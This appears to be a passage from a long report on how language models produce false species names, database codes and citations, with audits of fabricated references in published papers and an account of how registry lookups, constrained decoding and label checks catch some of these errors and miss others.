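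*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025), the largest test on species, covered 21,955 species from the Red List, the main international list of threatened species. In August 2025, it tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, all without web search. The models placed species in the right groups, from kingdom down to family, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. The average was 91.8% when the wrong options were closely related groups and 98.0% when they were random. Uryu supplied both the species names and the possible answers, so this test did not measure invented names either.

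The same models did far worse on facts about the species. On average, about 77% of the countries they listed for a species were wrong. A model can therefore give a correct name but be wrong about where the species lives, much as a genuine bird skin can have a false label.

### Latin names in unrelated papers

Species names have also turned up in papers unrelated to the species. *Fishy Text in Research Articles*, a newsletter article from January 2026, describes how Leon Xiao of the City University of Hong Kong kept finding *Parazacco spilurus* subsp. *spilurus*, a small fish, in papers on subjects such as muscle loss and frailty in old age. At least 20 papers contained the name. In an October 2025 paper on firefighters' knee and ankle injuries, every entry in the last row of one table begins with the fish's name. The same paper mentions "homo sapiens protective equipment", while another of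 its tables has "personal protective equipment".

Other papers contained the names of the common minnow, the paper mulberry, a tree called *Castanopsis chinensis*, and "Utetheisa kong". *Utetheisa* is a real genus of moths, but it has no species called *kong*. Checking all five names against a good database would show that one does not exist and that the other four belong to organisms the papers were not about.

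The leading explanation is translation software, but this is unconfirmed. The papers with the fish seem to come from authors at Chinese institutions, and most appeared after August 2025. All five names also occur in a long online novel that may be a translation from Chinese. Readers noticed that "Utetheisa kong" often appears where "space" or "air force" would make sense, and the Chinese words for both begin with *kōng*. If the readers are right, the moth's name arose in much the same way as the poppy name *M. jiajinshanensis*. But nobody has shown which program produced the names, and the authors who replied to questions did not explain them. The twenty papers were found by searching for a known phrase, so they can't be used to estimate how often false names occur.

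### Database codes

Codes are a cleaner test of a model's memory than species names, because nobody can work out a code from what it stands for. In the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, GO:0001822 means "kidney development" and GO:0060993 means "kidney morphogenesis". (An ontology, in this sense, is a structured vocabulary that gives each concept a label and a code.)

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave four models the labels of vocabulary terms and asked for the matching codes from memory. The models were now-old versions of Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on every vocabulary, but it was wrong far more often than right.

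The table gives GPT-4's results as percentages of all its answers. Bombieri and colleagues report how many answers were wrong and what share of the wrong answers contained invented codes. These figures give the split between the two kinds of error, assuming every wrong answer contained a code.

| Vocabulary | Labels tested | Correct code | Real code for something else | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
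| ICD-10 (diseases) | 11,494 | 37.5% | 43.6% | 18.9% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 12.7% | 80.6% | 6.7% |
| Uberon (animal anatomy) | 15,543 | 1.3% | 83.0% | 15.7% |
| Wikidata (general knowledge) | 30,000 | 0.7% | 84.3% | 15.0% |

Checking whether each of GPT-4's Gene Ontology codes existed would have missed over 90% of the wrong ones. GPT-4 was reusing codes, and gave only 12,308 different ones for the 42,854 labels. Random guessing would not explain the result, because a random seven-digit number matches a current Gene Ontology code only about once in 230 tries.

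GPT-4's wrong codes also tended to belong to related concepts. On average, about a third of the words in the correct label and the wrong code's label appeared in both. A biologist who looked up a wrong code would often find something that sounded roughly right.

Newer models may remember more codes, but codes still seem to have been a weak point for the GPT-4 family. In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for about 13,000 pairs linking a disease with a drug, a symptom or a gene, with a name and a code for each term. When they looked up the names in standard vocabularies, they found 98% of the disease names and 91% of the drug names from the disease–drug pairs, 80% of the gene names, and 61% of the symptom names. The symptom figure was lower largely because ChatGPT used everyday phrases, such as "facial redness", that the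 vocabulary does not contain. The codes were "often invalid or redundant", but Hamed and colleagues do not report how often.

A pair of names can be nonsense even when both names are real. A sample of the disease–drug pairs links breast cancer, asthma and high cholesterol with carbamazepine, zidovudine and fluoxetine. All six names are real, but doctors mainly use these drugs for epilepsy, HIV and depression. Hamed and colleagues checked whether both names in each pair appeared together in abstracts on PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. About 90% of the disease–drug pairs did in abstracts from 2020 to 2024. The researchers acknowledge that this check does not cover what the abstracts report about the connection. An abstract reporting that a drug had no effect on a disease would also count.

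No one seems to have published comparable rates for the accession numbers that databases give to DNA sequences or the catalogue numbers that museums give to specimens, although both matter a good deal in taxonomy. Databases issue accession numbers in long runs, so a made-up one would probably belong to some other sequence. A researcher would need a complete catalogue of a museum's collection to sort false specimen numbers into those that don't exist and those that belong to other specimens.

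### Citations that models write

False citations have had the most attention, perhaps because academics began to notice them soon after ChatGPT came out. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) summarised six early studies covering 732 citations, 51% of which were to works that did not exist. The rates ranged from 17% in one medical study to 94% in geography, but the geography figure came from only 18 citations. These results are for models from 2022 and early 2023, mostly GPT-3.5.

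The rate was lower in a later, comparable test. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write literature reviews about three mental disorders. Of the 176 works it cited, 35 (19.9%) did not exist.

GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the nonexistent works. Twelve of the DOIs were broken, and the other 21 (64%) led to real but unrelated articles. A hurried reader might be reassured when a real article opens and not compare its title with the one cited. Checking only whether the DOIs worked would have caught about a third of these false references.

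A false reference can be right in almost every detail. In *Phantom references and the peer-review crisis*, Kharchenko, Korneyev and Filimonova (2026) describe a review of North African insects submitted to their zoological journal. One reference gave a real journal, the correct year and volume, and real page numbers, but the article on those pages was by other people and was about weeds in legume crops. Another credited a paper on Moroccan insects to a real Moroccan professor whose subject is weeds. A third cited volume 12 of *Entomological Research* for 2020, when the journal had reached volume 50.

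Two reviewers had approved the manuscript, and the journal had provisionally accepted it. In the final technical check, a production editor noticed that many recent references had no working DOI. The editors then searched the cited journals' archives and found that a substantial share of the works did not exist.

### False references in published papers

Audits of published papers find much lower rates of false references than tests of models do, because authors may remove false references before they submit a paper, and many papers contain nothing that a model wrote. The errors these audits count are the ones that nobody caught before publication.

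In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. For each of the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number, they compared the paper the number belonged to with the paper the reference described. They used software and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to remove mismatches due to abbreviated titles and similar causes. They then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed and three other large databases. They counted a reference as fabricated if no database listed its title, and as a reference error if the work existed but the number belonged to something else.

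The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the seven weeks of 2026 that it covered. Three reviewers checked 500 entries blind and found that 91% of those the audit's system had labeled fabricated were fabricated.

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In the worst case it describes, a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that could be checked did not exist. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors. The rate of fake references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the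 help of ChatGPT would have started to appear in large numbers, but Topaz and colleagues could not establish the cause. Some of the rise may be due to companies that sell fraudulent papers or to changes in which journals the collection includes.

The audit probably missed many fabricated references, and the blind check could not show how many. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. Most of these were to websites, books and other works outside PubMed, but any invented papers cited without a number were excluded too. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference carried a number that belonged to another paper or to none.

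Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this gap by searching for titles. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post papers before peer review, and from a sample of journal articles in PubMed Central. They looked for each title in two large indexes, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed non-academic references and cleaned up the remaining titles for a second search, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for those on Google Scholar.

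Some references to real works always fail such a search, because of misprints or obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted the later increase as references to nonexistent works, rather than judging each reference individually. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 across the four collections.

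The two audits disagree widely on biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly one in 7,700 references, given an average of about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is one in 370, about twenty times as many. Much of the difference is probably due to invented papers that have no PubMed number. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may also be too high, since the increase in unmatched references could include real sources that the indexes lack, if researchers began citing more of them after 2022. Zhao and colleagues do have evidence that AI is a major cause. On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-written text also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44.

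Most of the false references got through the usual checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in manuscripts submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. Most of the papers had only one or two nonexistent references among many real ones, as might happen if authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking it.

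Google Scholar can also make nonexistent works look real. It creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it has no copy of the work, and a growing number of these entries correspond to no real publication. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their audit would have counted a nonexistent paper as real if enough papers had copied the citation. The Edinburgh botanists keep their zombie names on file to prevent this kind of mistake.

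Neither headline figure includes real papers cited for claims they do not contain. Zhao and colleagues describe this error as more common than nonexistent references and harder to detect, but they did not measure it. The editorial by Kharchenko and colleagues appears to contain an example. The editors write that early studies found 30% to 69% of model-written references to be fabricated, and they cite two papers, one by Athaluri and colleagues. According to Walters and Wilder, Athaluri and colleagues found a rate of 17%, or perhaps 23% with book chapters and websites included. The editors disclose that they produced their text in dialogue with Google's Gemini Pro, though a person could easily have made the same mistake. Both cited papers exist, so a search for missing titles would not flag either one.

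### Why rare subjects fare worse

A model can learn a code or a reference only from text that contains it, as with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument, so it should do worst on rare codes and references.

Bombieri and colleagues tested this by counting the web pages that contained both a code and its label. They sorted the Gene Ontology into fifty groups, from the rarest pairs to the most common, and found that GPT-4's accuracy rose almost steadily with frequency. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean that accuracy was higher in every group than in the one before. Averaging over groups makes the trend look more regular than it would for single codes, but the trend also held for all four models and for disease codes. In an extreme case, Pythia's accuracy on Uberon was zero, and 15,494 of the 15,543 Uberon codes do not occur in PubMed, one of the sources of its training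 text.

The wrong Gene Ontology codes that the three weaker models repeated most often tended to belong to well-known concepts. A question about an obscure process might therefore return the code of a well-known one. GPT-4 did not show this tendency.

Citations follow the same pattern, though the evidence is thinner. In the test of GPT-4o, 6% of the citations on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which are less studied. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 11 of 24 citations in a specialised review and 6 of 36 in a general one. Across all three disorders, however, the difference between specialised and general reviews could have been due to chance.

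Uryu likewise found that models did 6.5% better on vertebrates than on invertebrates. This is discouraging for taxonomy because most species are obscure. A model could do very well on a test of familiar birds and mammals and still be unreliable on beetles, where fewer readers would notice its errors.

In the published record, Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in social science and computer science. Neither field is obscure, so rarity does not explain everything. Authors in these fields use language models heavily, so more of their references probably come from a model.

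### Models that can search

A model with a search tool can copy a reference from a web page or database instead of relying on memory. This ought to help most with rare subjects, since a single page that gives the reference is enough if the search finds it.

Published comparisons suggest that AI tools with search still return nonexistent references. In October 2026, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reported that every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine, had returned some, including Perplexity, which searches the web. Most tools that made up references did so from their first answer, and repeating the question did not change the rate much. OpenEvidence may have avoided the problem by taking its references from an existing search system rather than having a language model write them. Among real papers, PubMed found 31 relevant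 ones that no other tool did, and Claude found 21. Studies like this take months to publish, so the models tested were probably older than those now in use.

The number of false references can rise because more authors are using AI models, even if each model makes fewer mistakes, so the rise does not show that models are getting worse. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest increase began in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. They suggest that new tools that search the web and compile references automatically may have contributed, though they did not test any of these tools.

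Kharchenko and colleagues think search has changed the errors rather than removed them. They believe authors now submit reference lists in which every work exists, but some do not support the statements they are cited for. This is plausible, and if true, an audit of titles could show improvement while readers were no better off. But they base the claim on their experience as editors and give no count.

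Nobody seems to have published the rate at which the leading models of late 2026, with search switched on, give false species names, database codes or specimen numbers. Software could count nonexistent names and codes fairly easily. Mismatched ones take more work because somebody has to know the right answer to each question. For obscure species, that usually means asking a specialist, and for a specimen number, it might mean asking the museum to check its collection.

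## How can a system check identifiers against a registry?

Researchers count false identifiers by looking them up after a model has written them. In registry-checked generation, a developer builds the same lookup into the AI system, so that a name or code reaches the user only if software has found it in a registry or taken it from one. Methods that limit what the model can write are stronger than those that test what it has already written.

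### Testing a finished identifier

A guide for people who use AI to fill scientific databases, ai4curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant*, recommends asking the model for both a code and its official label. Software then checks the pair against the registry. The guide's examples come from the Gene Ontology:

| What the model wrote | Is the format right? | Does the code exist? | Does the label match? |
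|---|---|---|---|
| GO:0005515, "protein binding" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GO:0005515, "DNA binding" | Yes | Yes | No |
| GO:9999999, "made up function" | Yes | No | No label to compare |

A format check tests whether "GO:" comes before seven digits. It would catch a missing digit, but models learn formats easily, and a made-up identifier such as GO:9999999 passes. An existence check rejects GO:9999999 because the Gene Ontology has no such term, but it accepts GO:0005515 whatever the model wrote beside it. If the model wrote "DNA binding", software has to fetch the official label of GO:0005515, "protein binding", and compare the two to catch the error.

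Comparing labels matters most for codes that a model recalls from memory, since most of GPT-4's wrong codes were real codes for something else. The label has to be the one the user meant, so it is safer for the software to keep the user's own term and compare the record with that. If a user asks about DNA binding and the model answers "GO:0005515, protein binding", the model's code and label match, but the answer is still wrong.

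Even when an identifier and its label match, the term may not fit the claim. A database entry might list GO:0005515, "protein binding", as a protein's function when the cited experiment showed the protein attaching to DNA. To find that error, somebody has to read the term's definition and compare it with the paper. A second language model could do this, but then the check depends on a model's judgement again.

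The guide does not report how many errors its rule prevents. It says the approach is harder to use when a registry lacks a good interface for automatic queries or the data are very new. It also tells developers to plan for network failures, since a failed query is different from one that finds no record.

### Web links and references

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how useful an existence check is for web links. Their tool, urlhealth, requests each page. If the site returns a "not found" error, the tool checks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If there is a copy, the link probably worked once and is now dead. If there isn't, the link was probably made up.

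Three models answered 435 expert-written questions and could use the tool to replace bad links before giving a final answer. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another breakdown in the paper, 1.8% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were probably invented, so its real improvement may be smaller. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automatic requests. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were working or at least accessible.

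A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software delete every flagged link.

A reference contains more details for software to compare than a link does. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model splits a reference into title, authors, journal and year. Software then fetches the closest matches from Semantic Scholar, an index of over 200 million papers, and scores how well each field agrees. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) queries three databases for each reference and returns a result within seconds. The system in *CiteAudit* (2026) also searches the web, and a separate program determines from the evidence whether the reference is real.

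Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five such tools, including CheckIfExist, on documents that contained invented references. The tools often gave a useful early warning, but they misread some references, gave inconsistent results, and could not find works that their databases lacked or recorded incompletely. An editor should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look for the work, not as proof that the reference is invented.

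Software can also use a database record to correct a reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references to 931 real papers. The prompt gave each paper's title and at least its first author, and the models could search the web, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. The average accuracy for individual fields was 92.7% for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

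In a separate second step, software fetched the paper's record from publishers' and library databases and checked that the titles roughly matched. The model then received both versions, with an instruction to prefer the record. Fully correct references rose to 78.3%, and the model spoiled only 0.8% of the fields it had already got right. When GPT-5 and Claude used the lookup tool while still searching, they spoiled 4.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch think it is easier for a model to compare two finished references than to search and correct at the same time.

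The test probably overstates how well the separate step works. Its lookup seems to have started from the benchmark's own link or DOI for the right paper, which a real user would not have if the model had found the wrong one. Much of the answer key also came from the same lookup tool. The results from lookup during the search may be closer to ordinary use. In that setup, the models filled in 49% of the missing fields but corrected only 15% of those that belonged to a different paper, since a model that has found the wrong paper will usually look up the wrong record too.

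### Choosing from a short list of records

A system can search the registry first and have the model choose from the results, instead of correcting the model afterwards. If the software accepts only an answer from that list, the model cannot invent a code.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OntologyAligner*, built a system of this kind for the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Software turns a phrase from a medical text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the terms whose numbers are closest. A language model ranks these candidates by their labels, synonyms and definitions. If its ranking disagrees with the search results, and the leading candidates are closely related in the ontology, the model ranks them again using those relationships. For the phrase "lack of sleep features", the model first chose "Sleep disturbance". On the second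 ranking it chose the correct term, "Insomnia", a more specific term under "Sleep disturbance".

Taking the closest record without any of these refinements gave the right answer for 80.82% of 13,390 phrases, while the full system reached 86.75%. Most of the improvement came from the model's first ranking, and the second added only 0.10 percentage points. Accuracy was 99.92% when a phrase exactly matched a label or synonym in the ontology, but 58.13% when it shared no words with them. Four recent language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within 1.4 points of one another on a smaller sample, so a stronger model would probably not remove most of the remaining errors.

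Song and colleagues also matched 767 species names from published texts to records in the taxonomy database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Their method was correct for 94.13% of the names, compared with 89.96% for the best earlier method. It matched about one name in 17 to the wrong record. Because every candidate came from the database, those errors would be mismatched identifiers, which a later existence check would not catch.

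A badly chosen exception can defeat a registry check. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes a hospital system that retrieves the ten closest codes for a diagnosis, drug or procedure and has a model pick one. If none of them is very similar to the text, the system uses the code the model first wrote from memory. The designers wanted to avoid replacing a right code with a wrong one, but this gives the user an unchecked code whenever the registry has no close match. Leaving the code blank would be safer.

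### Writing only what is on the list

Constrained decoding applies the registry while a language model is writing. Before the model writes each word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Software can set the probability to zero for any continuation that would not lead to a string on an approved list.

The software stores the list as a prefix tree, in which names share a path until their letters differ. Suppose a list contains three hawkweeds, *Hieracium breconicola*, *Hieracium chlorophyllum* and *Hieracium shoolbredii*. They share the path *Hieracium*, which then splits into branches beginning with b, c and s. In the Edinburgh botanists' test, ChatGPT gave Beacons hawkweed the invented name *Hieracium beaconsense*. With this tree, the model could still write *Hieracium b*, but only r could follow. Even if the model gave e a probability of 70% and r only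 5%, the software would rule out e, and the model would have to finish with *breconicola*, the correct name.

Fleshy-leaved hawkweed is not on the list, so the same tree would force the model to answer with one of the three wrong names, unless the developer had added an option such as "none of these". *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) notes that developers can also leave out real items they don't want, such as old ones. A botanist could similarly leave out names that are no longer considered correct.

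*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced this way of identifying things with a system called GENRE. Given a text that mentions "Leonardo", for example, GENRE has to write the title of the right Wikipedia article, "Leonardo da Vinci". A tree of all six million or so titles took up only about 600 megabytes. The researchers tested GENRE on six collections of texts using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system gives wrong answers or misses right ones. The average was 79.6 when GENRE could write anything, 85.1 when it could write only real Wikipedia titles, and 88.8 when it had a short list of candidates for each mention.

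In a separate comparison, De Cao and colleagues trained one version of GENRE to write article titles and another to write numerical codes for the same articles. The version that wrote titles was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the version that wrote codes. A title usually resembles the words in the text, but the model has to memorize which code belongs to which article. A system that constrains a model to a list of bare codes would have the same problem.

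More recent models also benefit from constrained output. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, tested six models on sorting four sets of short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, under fixed labels. Constrained output gave the best accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and set. With lists of 500 to 5,000 options, unconstrained models wrote a valid option 84–98% of the time, compared with 100% for constrained ones. But a valid answer can still be wrong. One very small model sorted 4.8% of the bank questions correctly without constraints and 24.8% with them, so about three-quarters of its constrained answers were valid but incorrect labels.

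Commercial services limit the length of such lists. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, OpenAI's service accepted up to 1,000 options and Google's failed at about 120, while the American version of the disease classification ICD-10 has 74,719 codes. Their software can prepare a tree for 100,000 options in 67 milliseconds, but it has to control the model's choice at every step, so it suits models that developers run themselves.

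Choosing the most probable branch at each step of the tree can also lead to the wrong name. Suppose that six names beginning with c each have a probability of 10%, and a single name beginning with b has 40%. The b name is the best answer, but the system will choose c as the first letter because the c names add up to 60%, and it will end up with a name that had a probability of only 10%. GENRE makes this error less likely by using beam search, which keeps several branches open at once. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (2025) finds that beam search still often drops the right branch early.

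### Leaving the code to ordinary software

*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) describes five steps in coding a medical text, from spotting a term to attaching its code, and identifies the last as especially prone to failure. A language model can instead write the term in plain words and let a lookup program attach the code.

Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *Structured prompt interrogation and recursive extraction of semantics (SPIRES)*, built this into a free program called OntoGPT. For example, the model extracts the words "garlic powder" from a recipe, and ordinary software finds the matching code, FOODON:03301844, in a food vocabulary. They tested the method by asking for the codes of 100 random Gene Ontology labels. GPT-3.5 got three right from memory and 98 with the lookup. GPT-4 Turbo refused to give codes from memory and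 got 97 right with the lookup.

These models are long out of date, and the test used official labels, so a plain dictionary search would have found nearly all of them. The main risk was that the model would change the words before they reached the lookup software. This seems to have happened with the disease vocabulary MONDO, where GPT-3.5 with lookup got 97 of 100 codes right but GPT-4 Turbo got only 18. In one case the system shortened "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage", and a lookup program given the wrong words will return a real code for the wrong disease.

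Caufield and colleagues also had the system read 500 abstracts and list which chemicals cause which diseases. In its best run, 69% of the links it reported were in the reference answers, and it found 32% of the links in those answers. Assigning codes by lookup does not help if the model has misread the abstract.

Another way to get more accurate codes from a model is to train it to memorise them. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that training on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. After further training on varied wording, the figure for real clinical notes was 69.20%. But such a model can still invent a code, and its knowledge goes out of date. The 2026 American code list has 459 more codes than the training set had pairs, and a lookup program would need only a copy of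 that list to be up to date.

References can work in the same way. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of over six million computer science publications. The model searches the database and chooses a record, but passes on only the record's key. Software then copies the reference from DBLP into a file, so the model never has to write out author names or page numbers.

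Szeider tested this on 104 deliberately vague requests, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table gives averages over three runs:

| Result | Web search only | Model copies from DBLP | Software copies from DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
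| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad, for example. With access to DBLP it stopped doing this, but it left out details such as DOIs and page numbers when it had to write the reference itself. The copying software's perfect record is less impressive because the correct answers used for scoring also came from DBLP. How often the model chose the wrong paper is a better test of its part in the work, and that rate hardly changed. Szeider blames the vague requests and suggests that the model should show the user the possible papers and ask which one they meant. The user would then be checking the content of the record, which no lookup program can do by itself.

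### Checks for people who name species

Taxonomists can divide the work in a similar way. *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL* (2025) describes two ways of checking whether each name on a species list was the accepted one or a synonym. In one, ChatGPT queried the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international database of species records. In the other, an ordinary Python program made the queries. The Python program has an advantage because it reports the status in the record and cannot fill in a missing answer from memory.

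The most detailed proposal for authors is Yin (2026), *AI-assisted taxonomic publishing*, in *Zootaxa*, a journal that publishes many new animal species. Yin uses a language model for checks that need only the manuscript and the rules, such as whether the paper has the required structure and is internally consistent. Yin leaves exhaustive searches to conventional databases without AI, because a language model may invent a citation and cannot read old literature that nobody has digitised. The taxonomist handles questions of history, geography and meaning, and supervises the process. Yin also supplies a long prompt for authors to run before submission, meant to catch mistakes that would leave a new name unrecognised under the animal code.

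This division seems sensible. A model that compares the parts of a manuscript might well notice a specimen number with an extra digit, like the one in the *Trichoderma* correction. But it would have to search the registry to discover that a registration number belongs to another name, as in the *Funiliomyces* paper. The paper's abstract reports no test of either the workflow or the prompt, so we don't know how many faults the prompt would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm. This could be tested by running the prompt on a mix of published papers, some with new names known to have failed the code's requirements and some with names that met them.

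## Where does checking against a registry fail?

Looking up an identifier shows only whether someone has recorded it. Registry checks can fail in at least six ways, some of which let errors through while others reject correct answers.

### Real identifiers on false claims

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, had three AI models answer unsolved questions in medicine using tools that search scientific databases. Of the 4,863 citations they gave, only about 35 (0.7%) had record numbers that did not exist. In a separate run, a language model compared the title and abstract of each real record with the claim and judged that 15.9% of the records did not support the claim and another 47% supported it only in part. A different model put the unsupported share at 10.6%, and people without medical training who checked a small sample objected to fewer still, so the rate is uncertain. Even at 10.6%, unsupported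 citations would outnumber invented ones by more than ten to one.

In one answer, a model wrote that a Covid vaccine had remained about 91% effective. This was roughly right, and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave, 34407296, belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Software could catch this error by comparing the trial's title with the title in the record. If the title and number were correct but the paper contradicted the claim, software would miss the error, because somebody has to read the paper to find it.

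Checking medical codes against a registry also fails to catch real codes assigned to the wrong thing. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three, 45% of the codes were right, 41% were real codes for something else, and 14% did not exist. If software had deleted every nonexistent code, just over half of Claude's remaining codes would have been right, and about a third of GPT-5.2's.

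Born and colleagues also had the models find the phrases themselves and choose each code from the five closest records in a search. Invented codes almost disappeared, but only 16–20% of the models' answers were right, compared with about 70% when they gave codes from memory. The right record may often have been missing from those five. Song and colleagues' more elaborate search, on a different vocabulary, led to the right term for 87% of phrases, so choosing from a list can work better than this. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival system, which they used to revise the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their product, and the general models may be better than these figures suggest.

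### Numbers that exist by chance

If a registry issues numbers in sequence, a made-up number will often belong to a real record. The table gives rough estimates of how often this would happen if a model picked a number at random.

| Identifier | Numbers the model might pick | Chance of hitting a real record |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed number | Any up to the latest one issued | About 9 in 10 |
| PubMed number | Any with eight digits | About 1 in 3 |
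| Fungal name number | Any with six digits | A little over half |
| Gene Ontology code | Any with seven digits | About 1 in 230 |
| ZooBank number | Any in the right format | About 1 in 10 million trillion trillion |

The PubMed estimates assume about 40 million records, numbered with few gaps. The numbering has passed 40 million, since Jeong mentions record 40578802.

The fungal estimate is less certain because Index Fungorum lists how the repositories divide the six-digit numbers into blocks, but not how many they have used. If they have used about half a million of the 900,000, a made-up number has about a 56% chance of belonging to some fungus. The chance also depends on the block. Numbers from 100001 to 489999 went to names already in Index Fungorum, so most of them are probably in use. The block from 900000 is for new registrations, and the corrected *Funiliomyces* names of May 2026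 had numbers slightly above 905000. If Index Fungorum issues these numbers in order, about 95% of that block was unused at the time.

ZooBank's numbers are long and mostly random. For example, the number for Zhang (2023), *Publication and impact*, is 38521B0F-2453-43E1-89F8-6D4AFDD0E88A. The format restricts a few of the characters, which leaves about 5 × 10³⁶ possible numbers. ZooBank had 527,127 names on record in August 2026, according to *An open ontology for biodiversity registers* (2026), a survey of biodiversity databases by the consultancy Tesseract Academy. If a model made up a ZooBank number, it would practically never match a registered one.

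A guessed species name can also match an existing one by chance, as when ChatGPT's guess *Hieracium viridiflorum* turned out to be on a few old specimens. Registries can't make Latin names long and random, so in large genera many plausible names will always be in use already.

These estimates are probably too low for real models, which often repeat numbers from their training text, as GPT-4 did with Gene Ontology codes. When registry numbers are long and random, a model has almost no chance of guessing a real one, but it can still copy a genuine ZooBank number from the wrong paper.

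Some registries end each code with a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits, as on a credit card. SNOMED CT does this, and in most of Born and colleagues' tests, the check digit was wrong in over 99% of the invented codes. Software could have rejected nearly all of those without consulting the registry. But this check can't detect a real code given for the wrong disease, because that code's check digit is correct.

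### Correct names that are missing

A registry can also lack a genuine name. Many programs that check animal names use a copy of ZooBank's data rather than ZooBank itself, and Tesseract Academy found that the copies were out of date. The copy at the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) dated from 28 March 2025. GBIF's software had tried to update it about once a week since then, but 64 attempts in a row had failed, and the page showed no warning. By late August 2026, the copy had about 48,000 fewer names than ZooBank, a shortfall of 9%. Another copy, at ChecklistBank, dated from January 2023 and had about a quarter fewer names than ZooBank.

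A system that relied on GBIF's copy that summer would have rejected the correct name of almost any animal registered in the previous 17 months. ZooBank's technical staff rebuilt the faulty connection on 29 August, and GBIF's next update succeeded.

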